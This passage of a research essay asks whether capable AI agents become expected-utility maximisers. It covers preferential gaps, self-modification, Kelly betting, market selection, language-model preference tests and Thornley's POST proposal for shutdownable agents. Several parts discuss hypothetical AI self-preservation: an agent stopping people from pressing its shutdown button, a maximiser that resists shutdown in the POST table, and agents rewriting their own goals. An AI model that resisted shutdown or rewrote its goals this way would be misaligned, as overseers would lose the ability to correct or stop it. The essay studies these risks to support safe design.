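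So the contract argument succeeds against agents that keep what they have by default, and designers who rely on vetoes should expect pressure to remove them. It does not show that an agent that already plans ahead would rewrite itself. But planning ahead makes that agent look more like a utility maximiser. If we count David's utility twice and John's once, anchovy and pepperoni are each worth 7 and mushroom is worth 4. An EU maximiser with those utilities would trade mushroom for anchovy and could either accept or refuse pepperoni for anchovy, as the randomised policy requires.

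### Trammelling

Trammelling is a worry here, because an agent whose every sensible plan fits some utility function might have gaps in its preferences that never affect what it does. In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that DSM does not cause trammelling when the agent knows what decisions may lie ahead. Their example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But it could equally well have gone to the water, so the observer has learned only which plan it picked.

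For an agent that doesn't foresee its later options, Petersen proves that the choice among the outcomes it originally found acceptable remains open if the later choices bring no new outcomes. If new outcomes do appear, some gaps in its preferences can close. Suppose the woman gives up the hospital job for the orchestra, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers her the hospital job with a smaller bonus. She must refuse, although she has no preference between this offer and the orchestra.

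This has a limit. The woman's options fall into two classes, hospital jobs and orchestra jobs, and she can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. However many surprises she meets, at least as many options stay open to her as there are classes. She will never have to treat the best hospital job as better or worse than the best orchestra job. The proof of this assumes that comparability is transitive and that the decisions involve no chance events.

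In an exchange below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought it helped little that those preferences aren't known beforehand. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't try to influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button. Wentworth feared that such a system would pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then stop people from pressing it.

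Petersen answered that the set of plans the agent finds acceptable hasn't shrunk. Suppose an agent is offered A, an improved A and B, and picks B. It might pick the improved A if offered the same three again, so its choice of B did not reveal a preference. The choice did not reveal indifference either, since a slight improvement to B would not settle it. As for the button, Thornley's proposal contains further conditions that govern what the system does, and Petersen had not yet worked out how they combine with DSM.

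Wentworth then restated his worry in terms of behaviour, asking whether a capable agent of this kind would ever spend resources to move from one side of a gap to the other. Another reader described a case in which it seems to. The agent can keep A, or swap it for B and later swap B for an improved A. Under DSM it may not keep A, so it must cross the gap at least once. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either B or the improved A, and has no reason to favour one over the other.

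If an experimenter starts many copies of the agent in different problems, no single utility function will fit all their choices. But an agent that lives once and plans its whole life at the start gives an observer only one plan, and some utility function will often fit it. That fit supports Wentworth if the aim is to predict one machine. It doesn't show that the agent's decision rule is unstable, because an agent can behave like a maximiser without wanting to become one.

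Suppose the woman could adopt a permanent exchange rate between medicine and music. Under DSM, she can already carry out any plan that a reasonable exchange rate would recommend. She would refuse the change if it cost a penny, since she could follow the same plan and keep the penny. She would accept it if it saved her a penny, perhaps because a single ranking is easier to store. If it cost nothing, her preferences would permit either choice. Agents with gaps in their preferences are therefore stable in a weaker sense than Everitt's realistic chess player, which strictly prefers to stay as it is.

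### An agent that prefers a coin toss

*Agents that don’t become maximisers*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, offers designs meant to resist becoming expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function U but maximises f(E(U)), where E(U) is the expectation of U and f is a function that rises in some places and falls in others. The expectation has to be taken before f is applied, because an agent that maximised E(f(U)) would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with f(U) as its utility.

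In Armstrong's example, three actions set U to 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants E(U) to lie between 4 and 6. Somebody will remove one action at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it has to fix its choices in advance without randomising, only two policies keep E(U) in that range. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other does the reverse. Both are cyclic and average 5. Each of the six transitive policies averages less than 4 or more than 6.

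This agent has no need to rewrite itself, because it can wait, take 5 whenever 5 is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. If the actions instead yield 0, 4 and 11, the cyclic policies still average 5, but no mixture of 0 and 4 averages more than 4 if someone removes the 11. Looking ahead, the agent would prefer a successor that follows one of the cyclic policies, so it rewrites itself and becomes even less like an EU maximiser. Armstrong himself called the design "highly unstable" in the comments.

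A simpler case shows what such agents do about maximisers. Suppose U is either 0 or 1, and the agent scores an option with expected utility x by f(x) = −(x − 0.5)². A certain 0 and a certain 1 each score −0.25, so the agent is indifferent between them. An even chance of each has an expectation of 0.5 and scores 0, the highest score possible. This violates independence, which requires an agent indifferent between 0 and 1 to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with 1. This agent strictly prefers the mixture of 0 and 1 to a certain 1.

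This agent would not immediately build a machine that maximises U, because the machine would make U equal to 1 for certain. It would rather toss a fair coin and build a maximiser on heads and a minimiser on tails. If it then ignores the result, it will want to toss again for as long as it can, like the couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston when they ignore earlier draws.

To stop, the agent can install a successor that remembers the first toss and acts on it. It can also build the maximiser if the coin lands heads, since both courses produce the same lottery. In the second case, an ordinary maximiser has replaced the non-EU agent by the time anything happens after the toss. The design is a counterexample to the idea that every agent wants to become a maximiser of its own U, but it is a poor example of a decision rule that lasts.

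A satisficer, which only needs E(U) to reach some threshold, may always turn itself into a maximiser, because a policy that maximises U clears the threshold if any policy does. This is why f has to fall as well as rise. Armstrong's agent also has an upper limit, which rules out pure maximisation. But the agent could still combine a 90 per cent chance of the most extreme maximising policy with a 10 per cent chance of failure, which Armstrong concedes is hardly any safer. The agent may also avoid evidence. If it aims to keep its estimate in the middle of the range, and a video would settle the question, it does better not to watch.

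### EU maximisers that would change themselves

Everitt's theorem excludes agents whose modifications affect what they observe. In practice, other agents may be able to read a machine's goals and treat it accordingly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an EU maximiser will then often have a reason to change its goals. For this to hold, it must care how others treat it, they must be able to observe at least part of its utility function, and it must expect the change to bring more utility as measured by the old function.

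Their illustration is a game in which Alice can play Nice or Mean. Suppose the machine gets 10 if she plays Nice and it gives her no reward, 7 if she plays Nice and it rewards her, and 2 if she plays Mean. The machine promises to reward her for playing Nice, but Alice knows that once she has done so, it will do better to keep the reward. She therefore plays Mean, and the machine gets 2. If it visibly rewrites itself to strongly prefer keeping its promises, she plays Nice and it gets 7. A reputation for honesty might achieve the same without a rewrite, though others will trust that reputation less if they know that the machine can change its goals at will.

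How much of its utility function an agent would change depends on its surroundings. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to please anyone, but Miller and colleagues think that one among many equals, all on the edge of survival, would abandon almost its entire original utility function for one suited to bargaining. In the paper they quote, Omohundro himself allowed for such exceptions. He wrote that an agent might deter attackers by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off. Self-Aware Systems adds cases in which keeping the old goals would be worse than changing them. A system that has become very poor may accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system may accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones.

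Prediction can also lead an agent to change how it chooses. An EU maximiser that updates on what it observes, and expects to face a counterfactual mugging, would keep its utility function but rewrite its decision rule beforehand to stop updating in that case, so that it would pay.

All the agents in these examples remain EU maximisers of some sort, either with new utilities or by evaluating policies, as a defender of expected utility can point out. But nothing guarantees that outcome. Suppose people agreed to switch on only machines with preferential gaps, and could check for them. An EU maximiser would then have as good a reason to give itself gaps as Alice's partner has to become honest.

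### Comparing like with like

For any decision rule, some offer would lead the agent to replace it, so a test that demanded unconditional stability would fail EU maximisers too. The test must instead compare the proposed design with an EU maximiser. Both sides should first agree on which problems the agent expects, whether anyone can read or predict it, how accurately it optimises, and what resources it takes to rewrite and run each rule. They then put the design and an EU maximiser in the same position and make each the same kind of offer. The design fails if it would replace its rule for reasons that would not lead an EU maximiser to replace its own.

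An EU maximiser keeps its decision rule if it optimises perfectly, can rewrite itself freely, and has goals that no one else can read. A counterexample must also keep its rule under these conditions. This rules out agents with cyclic preferences, agents that apply Buchak's rule to one problem at a time, and Armstrong's agent if it forgets its coin tosses. Resolute agents keep their rules, as do agents that follow DSM, though DSM agents would accept a complete ranking if it saved them anything. If others can read an agent's goals and reward particular ones, a challenger that changes itself to please them is doing what an EU maximiser would also do.

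If an agent would not keep its decision rule, we should also ask what it would become. Omohundro's prediction requires it to become an EU maximiser, but the cautious agents in Pettigrew's test mostly wanted to be slightly less cautious. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, an essay on what minds can grow up into, suggests that the EU maximiser may be only one of several forms that reinforce themselves. If a design would rewrite itself into another non-EU agent, the proponent can no longer use that design as a counterexample, but the defender of expected utility must then argue against its successor.

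## Would it do as well as an expected-utility maximiser with the same resources?

Suppose an agent wants more of every good but has no rate of exchange between them, so it trades only when it gains some good without losing any other. Its preferences have gaps, so it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. Nobody can money-pump it, and it has no reason to rewrite itself, because it doesn't prefer the results a freer-trading successor would bring to its present ones. But it never buys anything, because every purchase would leave it with less money.

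An agent like this might count against Gustafsson's norm, which concerns rationality rather than success. It isn't evidence against Omohundro's prediction or Yudkowsky's claim about the limit, because both are about powerful agents, and nobody denies that a weak agent can have gaps in its preferences. A counterexample to those claims must also perform about as well as an expected-utility maximiser with the same resources.

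### Choosing a measure

Some measures of success settle the comparison in advance. If we score both agents by the rival's own utility function, for example, the challenger can't expect to outscore a rival with the same options and beliefs. Suppose the rival values an apple at three bananas. Four apples then score 12 and four bananas score 4, whichever agent gets them.

Judging the challenger by its own preferences avoids this but makes the test too easy for a challenger with many gaps in its preferences. If the rival gets rich by trading, it will usually have less of something than a challenger that never buys, and the challenger then has no preference between their positions. The test still sets a sensible minimum. A challenger fails if it would rather have given its resources to the rival and taken whatever the rival achieved.

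Money, energy and other resources help with almost any goal, so counting them doesn't favour one side's goals much. But an agent that spends its money on what it wants will look worse than one that saves it, unless the count includes what it has spent. Luck also affects the total, so both sides have to agree whether to compare average results, typical results or the risk of ruin.

AI systems are commonly measured by the tasks they can complete. Levine describes one such measure, the time horizon. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that a system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it reached about sixteen hours in May 2026. Because people set the tasks, the measure doesn't depend on the system's preferences.

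For the same reason, success at tasks reveals little about preferences. Levine reports a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent must therefore have an accurate model of its surroundings, but it need not have a single ranking of the goals.

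### A bet at good odds

Defenders of expected-utility maximisation often argue that competition removes agents that violate the axioms. A simple bet shows how this selection works. In each round, a player may stake any part of their wealth, with a 60 per cent chance of winning an amount equal to the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it.

An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. Each round multiplies its expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so after ten rounds that expectation is about 6.2 times its starting wealth. The agent has a 0.6¹⁰ (about 0.6 per cent) chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth, and otherwise it ends with nothing.

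Now suppose the player always stakes a fraction f. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds they win about 60 per cent of the time, so the logarithm of their wealth grows by about

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

a round. This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The growth rate is then about 2 per cent a round. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956. The table gives wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

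| Stake each round | Average wealth after ten rounds | Wealth after six wins and four losses | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | Ruin |

If a thousand players stake everything each round, about six will have any money after ten rounds, and probably none will after twenty. If they each stake 20 per cent of their money instead, all of them will still have money after twenty rounds.

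The formula for long-run growth is also the expected logarithm of wealth after one round, so an agent with logarithmic utility also stakes 20 per cent. The comparison is therefore between two EU maximisers and is not a defeat for expected utility. The one that staked everything made no mistake by its own standards, because it accepted near-certain ruin for a small chance of enormous wealth.

An agent that isn't an EU maximiser can do just as well. Suppose its utility is the square root of its wealth. An EU maximiser with that utility would stake 38 per cent, but if the agent also weighs risk by Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.17, and judges each round separately, it stakes 20 per cent. The agent with logarithmic utility stakes the same fraction. The risk-weighting agent violates independence, and somebody could design a money pump for it, but nobody in this game does, so its wealth grows as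 fast as the logarithmic agent's.

The two agents stake different amounts at other odds. When the chance of winning is 90 per cent, staking 80 per cent of wealth gives the fastest growth, but the agent that follows Buchak's rule stakes 97 per cent. Its wealth grows by 31 per cent a round instead of 44. If the agents face a wide enough variety of bets, this agent will fall behind an EU maximiser with logarithmic utility, and so will every EU maximiser with a different utility function.

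### What markets select

Economists have long studied selection of this kind. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) describes travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. Someone who knew where the petrol was could predict this without assuming that any traveller had planned the route. Similarly, a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether or not it was trying to make the largest possible one, and it only has to do better than its actual rivals.

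*Evolution and Market Behavior* (Lawrence Blume and David Easley, 1992) made the idea precise for investors who repeatedly divide their wealth among assets. If all of them save the same share of their wealth, an investor with logarithmic utility and correct probabilities ends up with almost all the wealth, unless others invest in the same way. An investor who maximises the expectation of some other utility function can end up with almost none, while one who follows a suitable rule of thumb can keep a lasting share.

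In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to consume. They assumed that investors can insure against every possible event and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Survival then depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, and no longer on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient investors, those with less accurate beliefs lose out to those with more accurate ones. This result can fail when some risks are uninsurable, and investors with false beliefs may even drive out those with true ones. Since all the investors maximise expected utility, the model can't show that anyone who didn't would lose.

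These results therefore support Levine's guarded claim that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers, but not a much stronger one. Competition can make the survivors bet as if they were maximising growth in the kinds of bet they face, but it doesn't shape preferences that never affect growth. For example, two investors with equally good portfolios may differ in whether they can compare a career in medicine with one in music.

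Grace says incoherence could disappear if an agent reforms itself, its makers improve it, or coherent rivals outcompete it. She thinks all three incentives are real but doesn't know how strong they are, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Competition could also fill the world with maximisers without any existing agent becoming one. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* pointed out that agents with changeable values might leave themselves unchanged and build maximisers to work for them. Judged only by their wealth, these agents could be highly competitive, but part of their success would come from the maximisers they built.

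### The cost of consistency

Maximising expected utility takes computation that an agent could use for something else. If an agent takes one of two actions at each step and then makes one of two observations, a planner looking ten steps ahead faces about a million possible histories, and one looking thirty steps ahead faces about 10¹⁸. Shortcuts help with many particular problems, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning optimally in a partly observed world is, in general, PSPACE-complete. An efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that appear intractable.

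An agent that merely acts as if it maximised expected utility still faces this difficulty. If its choices always match those the calculation would produce, some process inside it has solved the same problem.

An agent can have consistent preferences using few resources. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and more than 20 million sets of three that might form a cycle. An agent can avoid every cycle by storing just 500 numbers, one for each outcome, and always preferring the outcome with the higher number. Finding good numbers takes more resources, because the value of an outcome depends on what it leads to. *Revealed Rationality* makes a similar point about language models, which could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and utilities.

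Suppose inconsistent choices cost a trading system $10 a year, and removing them would take $50 a year of computation. The system would do better to keep its inconsistencies, and might earn more by spending the $50 on price forecasts. A defender of EU maximisation can reply that capable agents will approximate it where doing so saves more than it costs, which is in situations that are common, involve large sums or attract exploiters. As computation gets cheaper, these agents should remove more of the remaining violations.

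This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the proposed counterexample must be compared with. No real computer can maximise expected utility exactly in a complicated world, so the counterexample should have to match the best program that the same computer can run, by the agreed measure. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called such programs bounded optimal in 1995. The best program may use many shortcuts that violate the axioms. A designer who chose it for its average score has maximised an expectation, but that doesn't mean the program itself has consistent preferences.

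### Companies, countries and people

The company board whose majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has a weakness even when nobody charges it for going round the cycle, because whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. If the board votes on Y against Z and then puts the winner against X, X wins. If it starts with X against Z, Y wins, and if it starts with X against Y, Z wins. Common rules of procedure do stop the board from going round the cycle, because members may not bring back a motion they have already defeated at the same meeting. This resembles Thornley's rule of never taking an option worse than one already turned down.

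Elections can have the same effect on a country if successive governments prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Grace compares this to a company with three chief executives in rotation, one of whom tries to expand into textiles and the next of whom tries to cut everything outside the main business. The company wastes a lot of effort even if none of them is trying to thwart the others.

Many democracies, like companies whose boards vote, have nevertheless done well against determined competitors, perhaps because voting helps to remove bad leaders or brings in more people's knowledge. But those competitors were also groups of people who disagreed with one another. Like Alchian's firms, the successful democracies only had to beat their actual rivals, none of which was an EU maximiser.

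Humans have far more resources and power than any other animal, yet the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. People notice more about a situation, such as whether an offer is fair, and so have more preferences that can conflict. Some of these violations may disappear once the outcomes include everything the person cares about. The comparison also depends on the axiom. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which both humans and other animals chose transitively, once researchers allowed for random variation.

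*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, famous humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. The survey measured impressions, though, and people may simply know more about the conflicting aims of a famous person than about those of an insect.

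In the discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, one defender of EU maximisation argued that we should expect the first species able to build an industrial civilisation to be incoherent, as humans are. Such a species can build a coherent agent much faster than it can evolve into one. This is speculative, but it explains how humans could be both powerful and incoherent without refuting the claim about the limit.

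### Do more capable language models choose more consistently?

Researchers can put thousands of choices to a language model, which makes it easier to test than a company or a country. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to choose one from each pair. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

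Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. The largest gave the answer with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. These results were the first substantial evidence that language models become more like EU maximisers as they get larger.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' results points the other way. When models chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, a hyperbolic curve fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and an exponential curve fit them worse. Suppose a delay of t months divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2t. An agent that discounts this way takes $1,000 now over $1,150 in a month, because the $1,150 is worth only $958 to it. But it prefers $1,150 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, and if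 it measures the delays afresh a year later, it will prefer the $1,000. Its preferences at each time are consistent, but it will pay to undo its earlier plans.

The forced choice between A and B also hides preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. They treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. To find a gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model still had no preference.

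In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose which of two questions to answer, or which of two work assignments to start, and had to carry out the tasks they chose. For questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. But several models strongly favoured options in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. For work assignments, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was only −0.25.

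Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since cyclical choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That reasoning is right if we want to know whether someone could exploit a model. The results are less convincing as evidence that more capable models have more orderly preferences, because part of the trend may come from weaker models choosing options by their position.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. They also tested whether adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than one of the first two, changed a model's odds of choosing one of those two over the other. An EU maximiser's ranking of two portfolios doesn't depend on whether a third is on offer. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

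| Smaller model, then larger | Transitivity | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B then 14B | 0.957, then 0.983 | 0.644, then 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B then 70B | 0.994, then 1.000 | 0.920, then 0.763 |
| GPT-4o Mini, then GPT-4o | 1.000, then 1.000 | 0.586, then 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, then Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857, then 1.000 | 0.498, then 0.503 |

The larger models' preferences were at least as transitive as the smaller models', but three of the four larger models were more easily swayed by an irrelevant option. Buchanan and Foster found that the irrelevant option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio, and changed which one it preferred only when the model was close to indifferent. In the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model also responded more strongly to real differences between portfolios, which may explain some of its sensitivity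 to the irrelevant option.

### What averages hide

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, each violating one of seven moral principles. Each model answered twelve sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more frequent choice in every pair. Random choices would produce such a ranking in only about one in 400 sets, so the models' choices were far from random. But only eight sets had a ranking that matched at least 90 per cent of the choices in every pair.

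Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared also changed a model's ranking, or how it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. But for at least three of those four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging may also have produced some of the order in Mazeika and colleagues' results.

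Inconsistent answers might still come from one ranking plus random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models and four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking and ordinary noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule far too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In one set of dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

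Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws one of them for each answer, so its combined answers can form cycles, as a board's votes can. One ranking was enough to describe the answers in eight of the 28 combinations of model and subject, and the best description of the others used more. The number of rankings showed no simple trend with model size. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, needed one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while the smaller Gemma 3 needed about two for the dilemmas and one for jokes.

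Models can also rank outcomes when asked but give up nothing for them. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off involving penalties such as shutdown, deletion or reduced capabilities. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and penalty showed a coherent trade-off, and in 26 the tests detected none.

### More reasoning and harder tasks

Many of these tests record a model's immediate answer. Buchanan and Foster made models choose with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step, and Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of the first token. Models may do better with time to reason. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that reasoned for longer. *Revealed Rationality* also reports that researchers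 have exploited language models directly with Dutch books and money pumps.

Hägele and colleagues studied a different kind of inconsistency. They gave models the same scientific questions, programming tasks and safety questions at least 30 times each and divided the errors into two parts, one from leaning towards the same wrong answer and one from variation between attempts. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variation. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but as variable or more so on the hardest ones.

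This is compatible with the results on reasoning and the axioms. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error from variation fell slightly in most of them. That share was higher when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question. Variable error also doesn't imply inconsistent preferences, since a chess player may want to win every game and still blunder in a different way each time. But if such errors accumulate over long tasks, a system with a consistent utility function may not behave like a maximiser. Averaging several attempts reduces the variation, but a system acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again.

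None of these models is a counterexample to the claim about the limit. They haven't had the chance to find and remove their own violations, and a violation that disappears with more reasoning is the kind Yudkowsky expects stronger optimisation to remove. A model whose choices depend on the order of the options also seems to have no stable preference, so its inconsistency is poor evidence that it does well by its own preferences. The consistent models don't confirm the claim either, since the tests covered few kinds of choice and mostly couldn't detect gaps.

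Persistent or harmless violations would count against Yudkowsky's claim. These tests come closest to showing them in three of Buchanan and Foster's four pairs, where sensitivity to irrelevant options grew. But Buchanan and Foster also found that training can reduce this sensitivity. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility function did so, raising its score from 0.920 to 0.948. When they trained it to be more cautious, the score fell to 0.800.

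## Can one design meet all four standards at once?

The way an agent meets one of the four standards can make another harder to meet. The sharpest conflict is between being unexploitable and not being merely a utility maximiser under another description. The precautions that protect an agent with preferential gaps from exploitation also make it easier to describe as a utility maximiser.

### How safety from money pumps can look like a utility function

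Suppose the woman who can't compare medicine with music has given up A, the hospital job with a $200 bonus, for B, the orchestra job. Under Thornley's rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality, she must then turn down A−, the hospital job with a smaller bonus. A defender of expected utility can argue as follows.

1. Her choice between B and A− depends on whether she has given up A. If she started with B, she might take A−, but after giving up A she never does.
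2. If her memory affects her choices, it belongs in the outcome. "A− after giving up A" is then a different outcome from "A− after starting with B", and some utility function over these finer outcomes fits what she does.
3. In this series of offers, even the finer outcomes are unnecessary. If A and B have the same utility and A− has less, she maximises utility. Her conduct also matches that of someone who drew a utility function at the start, favouring either medicine or music, and followed it from then on.
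4. An observer can do the same for any finite series of offers with certain results. An agent that avoids every dominated plan ends up with something that no available outcome beats, so the observer can give all the unbeaten outcomes one utility and the rest a lower one.

The more reliably she avoids losses, the less there is for a preferential gap to explain. The second step breaks the limits on re-description, because the only evidence that she cares about her history is the refusal that this concern is supposed to explain. The third step doesn't depend on the second and is harder to answer.

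The reply is that several plans were permissible at the outset. She could have kept A or taken B, and both would still have been permissible if A's bonus had been $300. The rival descriptions imply otherwise. If A and B had equal utility, an extra $100 on A would make A the better choice, and if she had drawn a utility function that strongly favoured music, she would take B every time.

An experimenter can check this with an artificial agent by saving a copy of it after it starts running but before it learns the offers. The experimenter then restores the copy a thousand times for each of three choices, with new random numbers each time.

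| What the saved agent is like | A or B | A with $100 more, or B | A, or B with $100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already has a utility function that strongly favours one job | Same job every time | Same job every time | Same job every time |
| It is indifferent between A and B | Choices divided | Always A | Always B |
| It has a preferential gap | Choices divided | Divided as before | Divided as before |

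With a thousand runs of each choice, chance would rarely shift the split by more than four or five percentage points. An agent that draws a new utility function whenever it is restored could also look like one with a gap. But no single utility function over jobs would fit its choices, so calling it a maximiser wouldn't save the claim.

The choices have to be fresh, because a single agent that makes them all and keeps the results can end up worse off, as did the agent that took four apples on Monday and four bananas on Tuesday. Good evidence of a gap must therefore come from separate copies of the agent or from choices it could not foresee.

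### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The most developed design with preferential gaps is meant to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. A system that prefers to keep running has a reason to resist. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, and its length is how long that takes. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

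A capable agent rarely knows when shutdown will come, so in practice it chooses between lotteries. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Together with three conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

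Thornley adds a condition he calls Neutrality. If a wheel decided your flavour at an ice-cream shop and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Neutrality applies the same idea to lengths. If X is better than Y given some length, and at least as good given every other length, the agent chooses X, even if Y would make a long life much more likely.

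Neutrality doesn't settle cases where X is better if shutdown comes early and Y is better if it comes late. For these, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms among lotteries that have a single fixed length. This gives a utility function uₗ for each length l. He puts these functions on a common scale using the agent's indifference between half-and-half lotteries, such as one that adds a dollar to a short life and one that adds it to a long life. He also assumes transitivity and a weak form of independence, restricted to indifference between lotteries with the same probabilities of each length. The agent then prefers X to Y whenever

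Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what X offers given length l, and the sums run over the possible lengths. An EU maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. This agent leaves those probabilities out, and Thornley calls the result Neutrality+.

A case with two lengths of life shows how the proof works. Suppose X has a utility of 6 in a short life and 2 in a long one, while Y has 3 and 4, so X's total is 8 and Y's is 7. Let A be a lottery with equal chances of the two lengths and utilities of 5.5 in the short life and 2 in the long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to A. Because of the common scale, the agent is indifferent between A and a lottery B that moves 2.25 from the short life to the long one, giving 3.25 and 4.25. By Neutrality again, the agent prefers B to Y, so by transitivity it prefers X to Y. The same method works whenever X has the higher total,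 because there is then enough utility to move.

The table applies the rule to three of Thornley's examples. The amounts are paperclips in the first pair and dollars in the others. The chance of each length is in brackets.

| Option | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Expected total | Sum without the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 | 4 |
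| Resist shutdown | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Take $1 now | 1 (1%) | 1 (99%) | 1.0 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 (1%) | 3 (99%) | 2.97 | 3 |
| Work | 1 (1%) | 101 (99%) | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 2 (99%) | 102 (1%) | 3 | 104 |

Both agents invest, but the one that maximises the expected total resists shutdown and works, while Thornley's allows shutdown and steals. Thornley argues that a neutral agent almost never resists shutdown, because resisting almost always uses time or energy that the agent could have put towards its goals. A machine with idle time might be an exception, since it could resist without taking time or energy away from its goals.

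### What training has achieved

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. The agent goes through the same world repeatedly. Its reward depends on how well it does for the length it has chosen, and shrinks each time it repeats a length. The agent therefore earns more reward by varying the length and doing as well as possible within each one.

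In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of the language-model results, so they reran those experiments with larger models, random ordering and brief reasoning before each answer. The October version of the paper contains the new results.

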